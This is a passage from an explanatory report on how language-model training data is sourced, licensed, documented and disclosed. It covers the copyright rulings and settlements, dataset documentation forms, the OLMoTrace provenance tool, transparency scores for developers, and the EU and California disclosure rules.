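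Anthropic later bought printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. The resulting text may be identical to the text of a pirated copy. If so, an auditor with only the training text could not tell which copy it came from. The court could tell because it had the company's records and staff testimony.

Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, a doctrine in US law that permits some copying without permission. He ruled that scanning purchased books was also fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) points out that Alsup did not decide whether downloading pirated books only for training could be fair use.

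Anthropic settled the remaining claims for $1.5 billion. A judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them. It covers far fewer books than the seven million copies downloaded because many copies were duplicates and a book qualified only if it had a standard book number and a timely US copyright registration. The settlement sets no precedent for other courts.

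### The fair use question in late 2026

US courts have not settled whether training on copyrighted text without permission is lawful. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in San Francisco, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case over pirated books. But he attributed the ruling to the plaintiffs' weak evidence and suggested that such training would be unlawful in many cases, because a model could flood the market with competing works.

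The first appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use decided against the developer. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld a judgment that Ross Intelligence had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright, according to Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). Ross had trained a competing research tool on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. The judges called it an "ordinary copyright case", reported in Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

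The ruling may not extend far. The law firm Sterne Kessler notes that Ross's tool found existing legal material and did not generate new text. The tool also did the same job as Westlaw, while a chatbot trained on millions of websites competes with only some of them. The decision does not bind the courts in California and New York that are hearing the largest cases.

One of those cases combines a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the Authors Guild and the New York Times. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from works without reproducing them. The publishers call the training unlicensed copying that produces competing products. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein accepted 56 briefs from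 outside groups on 6 November, and that he had not yet ruled.

### Training on permitted text

Some developers avoid the question by using only text that is out of copyright or that they have permission to use. The largest such collection is Common Corpus, with about two trillion tokens from public-domain books and newspapers, government documents, open scientific papers and permissively licensed code. That is about a ninth of Marin's 18 trillion. By the earlier formula for repeated text, four passes over Common Corpus would be equivalent to training on about 7.4 trillion new tokens, which is enough for a useful model but not for the largest training runs. The collection also contains a lot of old writing, because copyright in the United States usually lasts 95 years for books published before 1978.

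Kandpal, Lester and colleagues tested a similar approach in 2025 with the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters, one on a trillion tokens and one on two trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text. This suggests that public-domain and openly licensed text is not much worse for training than the same amount of unlicensed text, at least at that scale. But Llama 1 and Llama 2 date from 2023, and Meta has since trained models of about that size on 15 trillion tokens.

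An open licence label can be wrong, because anyone can post somebody else's article under a Creative Commons licence. A program that reads the label will still accept it. Kandpal and colleagues left out several sources for this reason. A public registry could help verify licences. Common Crawl's *CommonsDB, ISCC, Spaghetti, and Meatballs* describes an EU-funded pilot that had registered about 6.5 million public-domain and openly licensed works by September 2026.

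A less strict policy is to use the open web but leave out sites that refuse. A developer can apply refusals retroactively by checking each address in an old corpus against the site's current robots.txt. The Swiss developers of Apertus, an open model from 2025, did this with crawls from earlier years. This doesn't help owners of sites that have since closed, because there is no current file to check.

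In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, also from 2025, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on web text with and without the sites that had refused AI crawlers by January 2025. Excluding these sites barely reduced the models' general knowledge, but excluding major biomedical publishers lowered their performance on biomedical questions. This is plausible, since many websites repeat the same general facts, while few publish detailed medical research. The result is weaker evidence about knowledge of recent news, which comes largely from the sites that refuse most often. The loss in performance will probably grow if more large sites opt out.

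### Links, changed pages and hashes

Some datasets, such as LAION-5B, contain only a list of web addresses, and each user has to download the material from the original sites. The dataset's makers thus avoid distributing other people's work, but two users who download the material on the same list a year apart get different datasets.

Some of the difference comes from dead links. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. Other links still work but lead to different content, such as a newspaper's home page with today's stories or a shop's photograph of a newer product. Someone could also replace the content deliberately, for example after taking over an abandoned site. A download program saves whatever a working link returns, whether or not the content has changed.

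Dataset makers can publish a cryptographic hash of each file alongside its address so that later users can detect changes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 64-character code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single pixel or comma gives a completely different one. A user can compute the hash of a downloaded file and discard the file if its code differs from the published one.

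The test also rejects a picture that the website has only resized or saved in another format. The ISCC codes used in the EU registry are similar for similar content, so they can match a slightly altered copy. But they may also match a copy with a change that matters, such as a corrected number in a table. Neither kind of code can restore a missing file, so someone has to keep a copy, as Common Crawl does with its snapshots.

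Keeping copies makes a dataset reproducible but makes material harder to withdraw. The vet's article will stay in the April 2019 snapshot even if the magazine deletes the page and blocks CCBot, whereas a photographer who deletes a picture from a website removes it from all later downloads of LAION's list.

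## How large datasets are documented

Dataset makers use several standard forms to record what a dataset contains and how they chose its contents. Users need this information because a published hash can show only that a downloaded file is unchanged. Researchers designed most of the forms for datasets much smaller than a web crawl, and some of their questions have no answer for a corpus such as C4.

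### Datasheets, data statements and data cards

Manufacturers of electronic parts publish a datasheet with each one, giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that dataset makers do the same. The 2020 draft of their form has 53 questions, grouped by the stages of a dataset's life:

| Stage | Examples of the questions |
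|---|---|
| Motivation | Who made the dataset, why, and with whose money? |
| Composition | What does each item represent? Is the dataset a sample of something larger? Does it contain confidential or offensive material? |
| Collection | How and when did the makers get the data? Did the people concerned know about it and consent? |
| Preprocessing | What did the makers clean, remove or label? Did they keep the raw data? |
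| Uses | Are there tasks for which nobody should use the dataset? |
| Distribution | Who can get the dataset, and under what licence? |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors, and what happens to old versions? |

"Datasheets for Datasets" recommends that dataset creators read all of its questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans, and answer them as the work goes on. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the answers because they want the effort of answering to make creators think about what they are doing. When they tested the questions with product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions if these were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. They also state that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

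Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language data in 2018. A data statement records which variety of a language the text is in and who the speakers or writers were, according to Heger, Marquis and colleagues in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022). Users can then judge whether results are likely to hold for other people. For example, a program that scores well on posts by American students may do worse on letters from Nigerian farmers.

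A data card is a shorter kind of datasheet. Google published one with Open Images, a large set of labelled photographs. Hugging Face has its own version, the dataset card, which introduces a dataset on the company's website. Its template has five sections: description, structure, creation, considerations for use (social impact, biases and other limitations), and additional information such as the licence.

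### Croissant

People can read these forms, but software cannot easily search or compare them. The Croissant format stores the same kind of information as separate fields in a machine-readable file. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 fields from version 1.1. Ten are descriptive, such as name, creator, licence and language. The other 20 concern responsible use, including how people collected and labelled the data and what its limitations are. The large hosting sites Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML support the format. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, required a Croissant file with every dataset submitted in 2026.

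Hosting sites can work out a dataset's structure from its files, but someone has to supply the rest of its metadata. Arda and colleagues tested whether language models could extract this information from the papers that introduce datasets. The best of their 24 systems, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading each paper in a single pass, scored 0.71 out of 1. Some metadata fields are also ambiguous. People who checked the "publisher" field agreed no more often than expected by chance, because "publisher" could mean the site that hosts the dataset, the conference or journal, or the authors' institution.

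Few rules require the use of these forms. *TEDI* (2025) notes that no global standard specifies what dataset documentation must contain. One may be coming, since *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) draws on templates from a September 2025 "zero draft" of a standard.

### Three levels of documentation for crawled text

A laboratory that photographs volunteers can answer questions about notice and consent from its signed forms. The consent question can also be answered for C4, since nobody asked the writers for permission. Questions about who the writers were can't be answered, because neither Common Crawl nor Google recorded their age, background or native language. The central fields of a data statement therefore stay empty.

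Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that makers of scraped datasets often can't request consent or gather such details. They tell makers to leave out questions that do not apply, but a reader of the finished form can't tell whether a missing question was irrelevant or just awkward to answer.

Dodge and colleagues suggest instead documenting a web corpus at three levels: the metadata, the text, and the text that the makers excluded. The short record for C4 below follows that plan, using figures from the audits described earlier. An entry is "known" if anyone could check it against published files or rules, "estimated" if it depends on a sample, a classifier or indirect evidence, and "unknowable" if no record exists for the corpus as a whole.

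| Level | Entry | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Source | Common Crawl, April 2019 | Known |
| Metadata | Size | 365 million documents, 156 billion tokens, 305 GB compressed | Known |
| Metadata | Largest website | patents.google.com | Known |
| Metadata | Age of the text | Mostly 2011 to 2019, by first date in the Internet Archive | Estimated |
| Metadata | Authors' countries | 51.3% of pages on servers in the United States | Estimated, poorly |
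| Metadata | Authors' age and background | None | Unknowable |
| Included text | Language | English, according to langdetect | Estimated |
| Included text | Phone numbers | About 19.7 million | Estimated |
| Included text | Test questions | Exact copies counted for some benchmarks | Known for those copies only |
| Excluded text | Filtering rules | Published in full | Known |
| Excluded text | Removed by the blocklist | About 30 million documents | Known |
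| Excluded text | Subjects of those documents | 31% in largely sexual clusters | Estimated |
| Excluded text | Pages the crawler never found | None | Unknowable |

The status column matters because people who copy a figure often drop the qualification. Readers can then easily take "51.3% of pages are on American servers" to mean that half of all authors are American.

Exclusions need their own record because they can affect a model in ways that are hard to trace. Google trained T5's tokenizer on C4's English text after the blocklist had removed every page containing "sex", so the tokenizer splits the word into "s" and "ex". Someone with only a list of C4's websites could not have explained this split.

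### Hosted copies and search indexes

With a copy of a corpus, users can investigate questions that its documentation doesn't cover. Besides hosting copies of C4, Dodge and colleagues set up a page where people could report problems and an index for searching the text. They promised to keep the index online only until the end of 2021. Hosting a document costs almost nothing, but running a search index means continuing to pay for servers.

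Infini-gram, a later search engine, can count how often any phrase occurs in a corpus of trillions of tokens and find the documents that contain it. It relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. Suppose the whole corpus is "the ferry leaves the island". This is its sorted list:

| Place in the list | Text from this position onward | Position in the corpus |
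|---|---|---|
| 1 | ferry leaves the island | 2 |
| 2 | island | 5 |
| 3 | leaves the island | 3 |
| 4 | the ferry leaves the island | 1 |
| 5 | the island | 4 |

All occurrences of a phrase are next to one another in the list. "The" starts the fourth and fifth entries, so it occurs twice. To find a phrase, the program looks at the middle entry, works out which half of the list the phrase must be in, and repeats the process with that half. About 42 steps are enough for a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens.

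The program can also use the list to find partial matches. The phrase "leaves the harbour at noon" is not in the corpus, but in alphabetical order it would come between "island" and "leaves the island". The entry that shares the longest opening with a phrase is always next to the place where the phrase would go. Here that entry is "leaves the island", so the longest match is "leaves the". The program finds this match with one search instead of trying every shorter version of the phrase.

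### From a model's answer to its training text

The Allen Institute for AI uses this method in OLMoTrace, which searches the complete training data of its OLMo models for passages that also occur in a model's answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Starting from each token of the answer, the program finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training data. It discards any run that lies inside a longer one.
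2. It keeps the most distinctive runs, one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each run.
4. It merges overlapping runs, and also passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the question and the answer.

In the second step, the program multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest products. Four tokens that each make up 1% of the training data give 10^−8. Two tokens that each make up a millionth give 10^−12, so the program ranks the shorter run higher because its tokens are rarer. When the researchers kept the longest runs instead, the documents were less relevant.

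In a test on 98 conversations, the first three steps took an average of 4.5 seconds for answers of about 458 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated the documents' relevance from 0 to 3. The top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50, so many results were only loosely related to the answer.

The matches can still be useful. When an OLMo model stated that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", OLMoTrace found the same words in the model's training data, along with a web address that a user could follow to judge the source. But the same searches can make personal details and copyrighted text in the data easier to find.

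### Why a match does not prove a cause

A match proves that the words were in the training data, but Liu and colleagues warn against concluding that the document caused the answer or supports what the answer says.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates OLMoTrace with a short biography of the singer Celine Dion. One matching passage is "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began", which contains her birthplace and the start of the next clause. The guide describes the process as identifying and attributing memorised content, which is more than the evidence supports. Many web pages probably describe her birthplace in similar words. The model may have learned from all of them, and might have written the same sentence even if the corpus had not included the document OLMoTrace displays.

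A document can also influence an answer without sharing a long run of words with it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested searches for the source of code whose variables had been renamed. OLMoTrace did better than the study's main alternative on passages of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranks in the results, because each new name breaks the match and the short pieces that remain occur in many other programs.

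The direct way to test whether a document caused a model's answer is to remove the document, retrain the model and ask the same question, but this costs far too much for a large model. Influence functions estimate the effect from how each training example would change the model's parameters. Liu and colleagues consider these calculations too expensive for trillions of tokens.

Even tests of causal methods often rely on matching content. *TRAK* (2023) defines fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause a model to produce a fact. In the benchmark it uses, researchers train a model further on a set of abstracts and pick out the facts it gets right only after this training. A method scores well if it finds abstracts that state those facts. Such an abstract is a likely cause, but the benchmark does not check whether the model would have gotten the fact wrong without training on it.

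### What the OLMo project releases

OLMoTrace is possible because the Allen Institute publishes its training data. As Barolo explains, the institute released Dolma, the corpus for the first OLMo models, and for OLMo 2 it also released the code, training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Liu and colleagues list the data for one OLMo 2 model, which has 32 billion parameters, by training stage:

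| Stage | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.08 billion | 4,575 billion |
| Mid-training, on a smaller mixture | 81 million | 34 billion |
| Post-training, to adapt the model to users' requests | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion |

The mid-training row leaves out sources that already appeared in pretraining. Separating the stages lets an outsider see at which stage a piece of text entered the training data. For example, when the model solved a math competition problem, OLMoTrace found one line of its calculation word for word in the post-training data. Someone with access only to the pretraining corpus might have concluded that the model had generated the line without having been trained on it.

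Even a release this complete leaves gaps beyond those about authors and consent. The pretraining data includes text from DCLM, so anyone who wants to know what the filters removed must consult that project's records.

Dolma is also a small part of the text its builders started with. Barolo puts the raw text at about 200 terabytes. At roughly four bytes per token, Dolma's three trillion tokens take up about 12 terabytes, or 6% of that. Most of the web pages left out should still be in Common Crawl's archive, but a researcher would have to process the old snapshots again to study them.

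Publishing the filters makes that kind of work possible, as it did for the researchers who reconstructed FineWeb's.

### Whether dataset makers fill in the forms

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. Of these, 58.2% had a dataset card, but only 30.9% had a card with any text. The datasets with text on their cards accounted for 95% of downloads.

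Popular datasets also had more complete cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% of cards had some content in all five sections, compared with only 7.9% among datasets with no downloads. The study can't show whether good cards attract users or whether makers of popular datasets write better cards because users ask them questions.

Makers fill in some sections far more often than others. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) checked 321 cards and reports how much of each section had full or partial content:

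| Section of the card | Share with content |
|---|---|
| Description | 68% |
| Structure | 67% |
| Additional information | 46% |
| Creation | 17% |
| Considerations for use | 9% |

Even in the 100 most popular dataset cards that Yang and colleagues studied, considerations for use made up only 2.1% of the text. Five people also gave 150 randomly chosen cards scores out of 5. Descriptions of the dataset averaged 2.92, and accounts of how its makers had processed it averaged 1.21. A typical card therefore helps programmers load the data but contains little that would help anyone audit it.

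Later counts, on different samples, show similar gaps. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) covers 554,300 datasets on Hugging Face. All have a creation date and a download count, which the site can record automatically, but only 12.9% have a task label and 10.2% a language label. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 3,338 datasets and found that 34.7% had no README file, which holds the card's text, and 96.5% had no separate licence file, though some of those may name a licence elsewhere.

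The problem extends beyond Hugging Face. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found poor documentation among the most popular datasets in four repositories. Popular datasets tend to be old. Many date from a time when people cared less about documentation, and their makers have not updated the records since.

Research papers are often more informative than cards. Arda and colleagues looked for Croissant's 30 fields in 602 papers about datasets, most of them widely downloaded, and found an average of 19.2 per paper. Over 90% of the papers discussed limitations, while fewer than 25% said when the makers had collected the data. These figures are approximate, because a language model filled in the fields for 500 of the papers and nobody checked the results. But the papers differ enough from the cards to suggest that makers often know a dataset's limitations and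 leave them off the page most users see.

### Effects on the people who read and write documentation

Boyd, in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether datasheets change what readers notice. She gave 23 engineers an unfamiliar face-recognition dataset with ethical problems and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Those who also had a datasheet noticed ethical issues earlier and more often, and relied heavily on the datasheet to understand them. The study was small and used a single dataset in a simulated task, so it is weaker evidence about what engineers would do at work under a deadline.

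The results for people who write dataset documentation are less encouraging. Heger and colleagues asked 14 practitioners at a large technology company to answer the datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently used. The participants thought documentation was useful, but they cared more about whether they had permission to use a dataset than about whether they should use it. They did not connect the questions with possible harms, and had trouble judging what someone unfamiliar with the dataset would need to know. They also wanted to automate as much of the work as possible.

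Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because they expected that writing them would make people reflect. If it often doesn't, automation may do less harm than they feared. Heger and colleagues caution that they did not test datasheets as designed, because participants received all the questions at once, without guidance, for a dataset that already existed.

### The objection that documentation comes too late

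*Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) observes that people mostly document data they already have. A well-documented dataset may therefore still have been carelessly collected. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, Bender, Gebru and two colleagues warned of "documentation debt", in which a dataset has no documentation and is too large to document afterwards. They argued that developers should budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much data as they can document.

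*Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020) offers a template for planning a dataset before collecting it. The makers write down why they need the data, where it should come from, what it should not be used for, and whom they consulted. Had Google used this template for C4, it would have written a plan before filtering any pages. It could then have compared the finished dataset with the plan, and might have asked why patents were the largest source.

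The way corpus builders work suggests a reply to this objection. Nobody can describe the contents of a crawl before it happens, and size is less of an obstacle than the objection implies, since Elazar and colleagues could analyse all of C4 for a few hundred dollars. Limiting the size of datasets would also hold models back, because they generally improve with more text. Critics who object only to datasets they can inspect may also give developers a reason to keep their data private.

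This reply is convincing for anything software can count, but counting after a release cannot undo it, as LAION-5B showed. A later audit also cannot obtain consent from the people who wrote the pages a crawler has already taken.

Planning ahead would also have preserved information that C4's filters removed, such as bylines and copyright notices. A builder who expected users to ask about authors and licences could have copied these lines into separate fields before filtering the text. Someone could still recover many of these lines from the HTML in Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot.

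## What developers disclose about their training data

The developers of the leading commercial models publish far less about their training data than Google did about C4. In 2020 OpenAI still named its sources. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) listed five in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3:

| Source | Tokens available | Share of the training text |
|---|---|---|
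| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 60% |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 19 billion | 22% |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% |
| English Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Pages linked from Reddit made up less than 4% of the available tokens but 22% of the training text, so OpenAI gave them nearly six times their proportional weight. The paper described the quality filter in enough detail for Gururangan and colleagues to rebuild it, but it did not identify the books in Books1 and Books2.

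Laboratories now publish a system card with each major model, which mostly covers its abilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public internet material, other datasets (some of them private) and synthetic data. OpenAI's disclosure under a California law is similar. According to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026), it lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Both descriptions are general enough to fit almost any large language model of 2026.

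### How closed developers score

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no requirements covering how they build, release and monitor their main models. Twenty concern training data, including one to name the five largest sources of each kind. The average overall score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

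IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, averaged 78, with IBM scoring 95. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model.

The drop from 58 to 41 exaggerates the change, because the researchers revised the requirements and added companies such as xAI that scored poorly. But scores also fell for most companies assessed in both years, including OpenAI by 14 points, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. Some had stopped publishing information they used to disclose.

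Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into reporting. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, while the researchers compiled the other six from public information, including those for all three companies in the lowest group. The index covers 2025 models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, so it doesn't show how the same companies documented their 2026 models.

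### An audit of 41 open releases

Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the parameters, but many disclose little about their training data. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored 41 releases from 17 model families on 24 of the index's requirements, all applied to pretraining. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to search the technical reports and propose scores, then both checked every score against the documents.

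The 27 open-weight releases met an average of 5.19 requirements, and the 14 fully open ones met 16.07. The groups did not overlap, since the best open-weight release scored 10 and the worst fully open one 14. These are some of the results:

| Requirement | Open-weight releases meeting it (of 27) | Fully open releases meeting it (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training data | 23 | 14 |
| Methods used to acquire the data | 5 | 14 |
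| Largest public datasets | 1 | 8 |
| Methods used to process the data | 10 | 14 |
| Shares of each language | 2 | 0 |
| Shares of each subject or type of site | 0 | 3 |
| Enough detail for others to rebuild the data | 0 | 14 |
| Overlap with the tests used for evaluation | 0 | 0 |

Most developers therefore report how much data they used, but very few report what it consisted of. The requirements in the last rows of the table are strict. To get credit for languages, a developer must give the share of every language that makes up at least 1% of the data and explain how it identified the languages. For test overlap, it must report a figure for every evaluation it publishes. Meta measured overlap for several important benchmarks in its Llama 3.1 report but got no credit because it left others out.

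Islam and Zaman also compared each release with the next one in its family. The score fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Overall, developers lost credit for a requirement 38 times and gained it 28 times. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 for its first three releases to 3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Llama 1 received a total score of 10, Llama 2 a 6 and Llama 3.1 an 8. For Llama 1, Meta named seven sources with their shares, including Common Crawl at 67%, C4 at 15%, and Wikipedia, GitHub and books at 4.5% each. For Llama 2, it described only a new mix of publicly available sources. For Llama 3.1, it gave four broad categories: 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. It also explained in detail how it had cleaned the data, which raised its processing score from 0 for Llama 2 to 3, the same as for Llama 1. But its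 acquisition score fell from 2 to 1 to 0 over the three releases, and the Llama 3.1 report does not name the collections its web pages came from.

A total score can also stay the same when a model loses credit for some requirements. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3 gained credit for three requirements, including the shares of different kinds of text, and lost credit for three others, including the computation used in the final training run.

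The size of the gap between the two groups depends partly on how the researchers defined them. A release counted as fully open if its developers provided training code and enough information about the data, and two of the 24 requirements cover almost exactly that. Four more concern data from users and licensed sources. A developer that used neither could earn all four points by saying so, which probably explains why nearly every fully open release earned them. These six requirements account for about 5.7 of the 10.9 points separating the two averages.

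Comparisons between releases have other limits. All 24 requirements have equal weight, so naming the company that supplied the computers counts as much as naming the main sources of text. Islam and Zaman credited earlier documentation only if the developer stated that it still applied, so some apparent declines in disclosure may reflect unchanged methods that the developer didn't mention again. They scored the documentation available in 2026 rather than at release, so older models had more time to accumulate it. Most models in the sample have technical reports, so releases with less documentation are probably underrepresented.

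### The public summary required by the EU

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, the summary is meant partly to provide transparency about copyrighted text in the training data. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025 and also covers open models. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives developers until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before 2 August 2025.

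*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the three-part template that developers must fill in. The first part covers the developer, the model and the approximate amount of each type of data. The second lists data sources under six headings: public datasets, private datasets, crawled pages, user data, synthetic data and anything else. The third covers respect for copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* adds that companies that substantially modify someone else's model need to report only the data they added, and that developers who keep training a model must update its summary every six months.

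According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers have to list the websites that supplied the most crawled data. The template asks for the top 10% of domain names by amount of content or, for small companies, the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. For a corpus with C4's 15.7 million websites, the top 10% would be about 1.6 million names. A newspaper could easily check whether it was listed, but a poultry keeper's site with a few short pages would probably fall below the cut-off.

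The leading developers were slow to comply. By 12 January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found only five summaries, none from a major developer. In March, OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published any, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* in Tech Policy Press. The EU's AI Office could not enforce the rule until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

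More summaries then appeared. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, counted 39 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published five days after enforcement began. Its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries and 46 more models that seem to need one, but for which the researchers could find none. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary, but the tracker now also includes DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent.

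Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, EU regulators asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and contacted developers that had not published a summary. A company that does not answer can receive a second request and then a fine.

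### What readers learn from two summaries

The lab grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5 got a C and a D+. The French company Pleias, which trains on permitted text, got an A+ for both. The grades reflect the researchers' reading of the rules, which the AI Office may interpret differently.

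Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) states that Claude Opus 5's training data included more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, collected pages from March 2024 to July 2026. Anthropic also used chats and coding sessions from users who had allowed it, and "acquired physical texts", which presumably include printed books it has scanned.

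The entry for crawled websites is much vaguer. It lists kinds of site, such as technical documentation and "document sharing sites", and domain endings such as .com and .org, but names no websites. A website's owner can therefore learn which crawler to block, but not whether ClaudeBot has already collected the site's pages. In August the AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most also named Common Crawl without saying which snapshots they used, so readers could not look up the pages in its archive.

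OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", which is clearer than Anthropic's answer to the same question, "Not applicable". But OpenAI's description of the data also covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so readers can't tell whether a later release used a different mixture. Anthropic publishes separate summaries for models in the same family, which makes such differences easier to see.

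Far more detail is possible. Soofi S is an open model for German and English, built by a consortium with German government funding. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, account for its data one dataset at a time. Their technical report is not an EU summary, but it answers many of the same questions:

| Question | Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 | Technical report for Soofi S |
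|---|---|---|
| How much text? | More than 10 trillion tokens | 26.68 trillion tokens, with a figure for each training stage |
| Which public datasets? | Common Crawl, and unnamed datasets on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face | Each dataset, with its token count and number of repetitions |
| Which languages? | Seven examples | Token counts for each language |
| Which licensed sources? | "Yes", with no names | Aggregate figures and exact shares of the mixture |
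| Which sources did the developers consider but leave out? | No information | Listed with zero repetitions |

With the Soofi S figures, a researcher could work out how much of the training text was German, or look for a benchmark's questions in the public datasets. The counts for individual datasets are less exact than the total because, for the first two of three training phases, they come from the datasets' own descriptions. The figures are also broken down only by dataset, so someone looking for a particular website would still have to search each one.

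### California's law

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data in twelve categories, including how they acquired and cleaned it and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares the disclosures that policymakers want from such rules to nutrition labels, which give consumers clear, digestible information.

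Orr considers the first disclosures too vague for that purpose. Copyright holders cannot tell from OpenAI's disclosure, for example, whether the company used their work. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets and violate its freedom of speech. A federal court in California ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing.

Orr also argues that longer lists of contents would not be enough to hold developers to account, because the public would still not know why developers chose some sources and rejected others. This is a fair criticism of the laws, but the lack of such lists matters too, because a newspaper needs a list of sources to find out whether a developer took its articles.

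### What outsiders can infer without disclosure

Researchers have developed membership tests, which use a model's responses to estimate whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest test measures the model's loss on the text. A low loss suggests that the model has seen the text, but it may also mean that the text is easy to predict, as a standard cookie notice is. Some tests therefore compare the loss with another model's loss on the same text.

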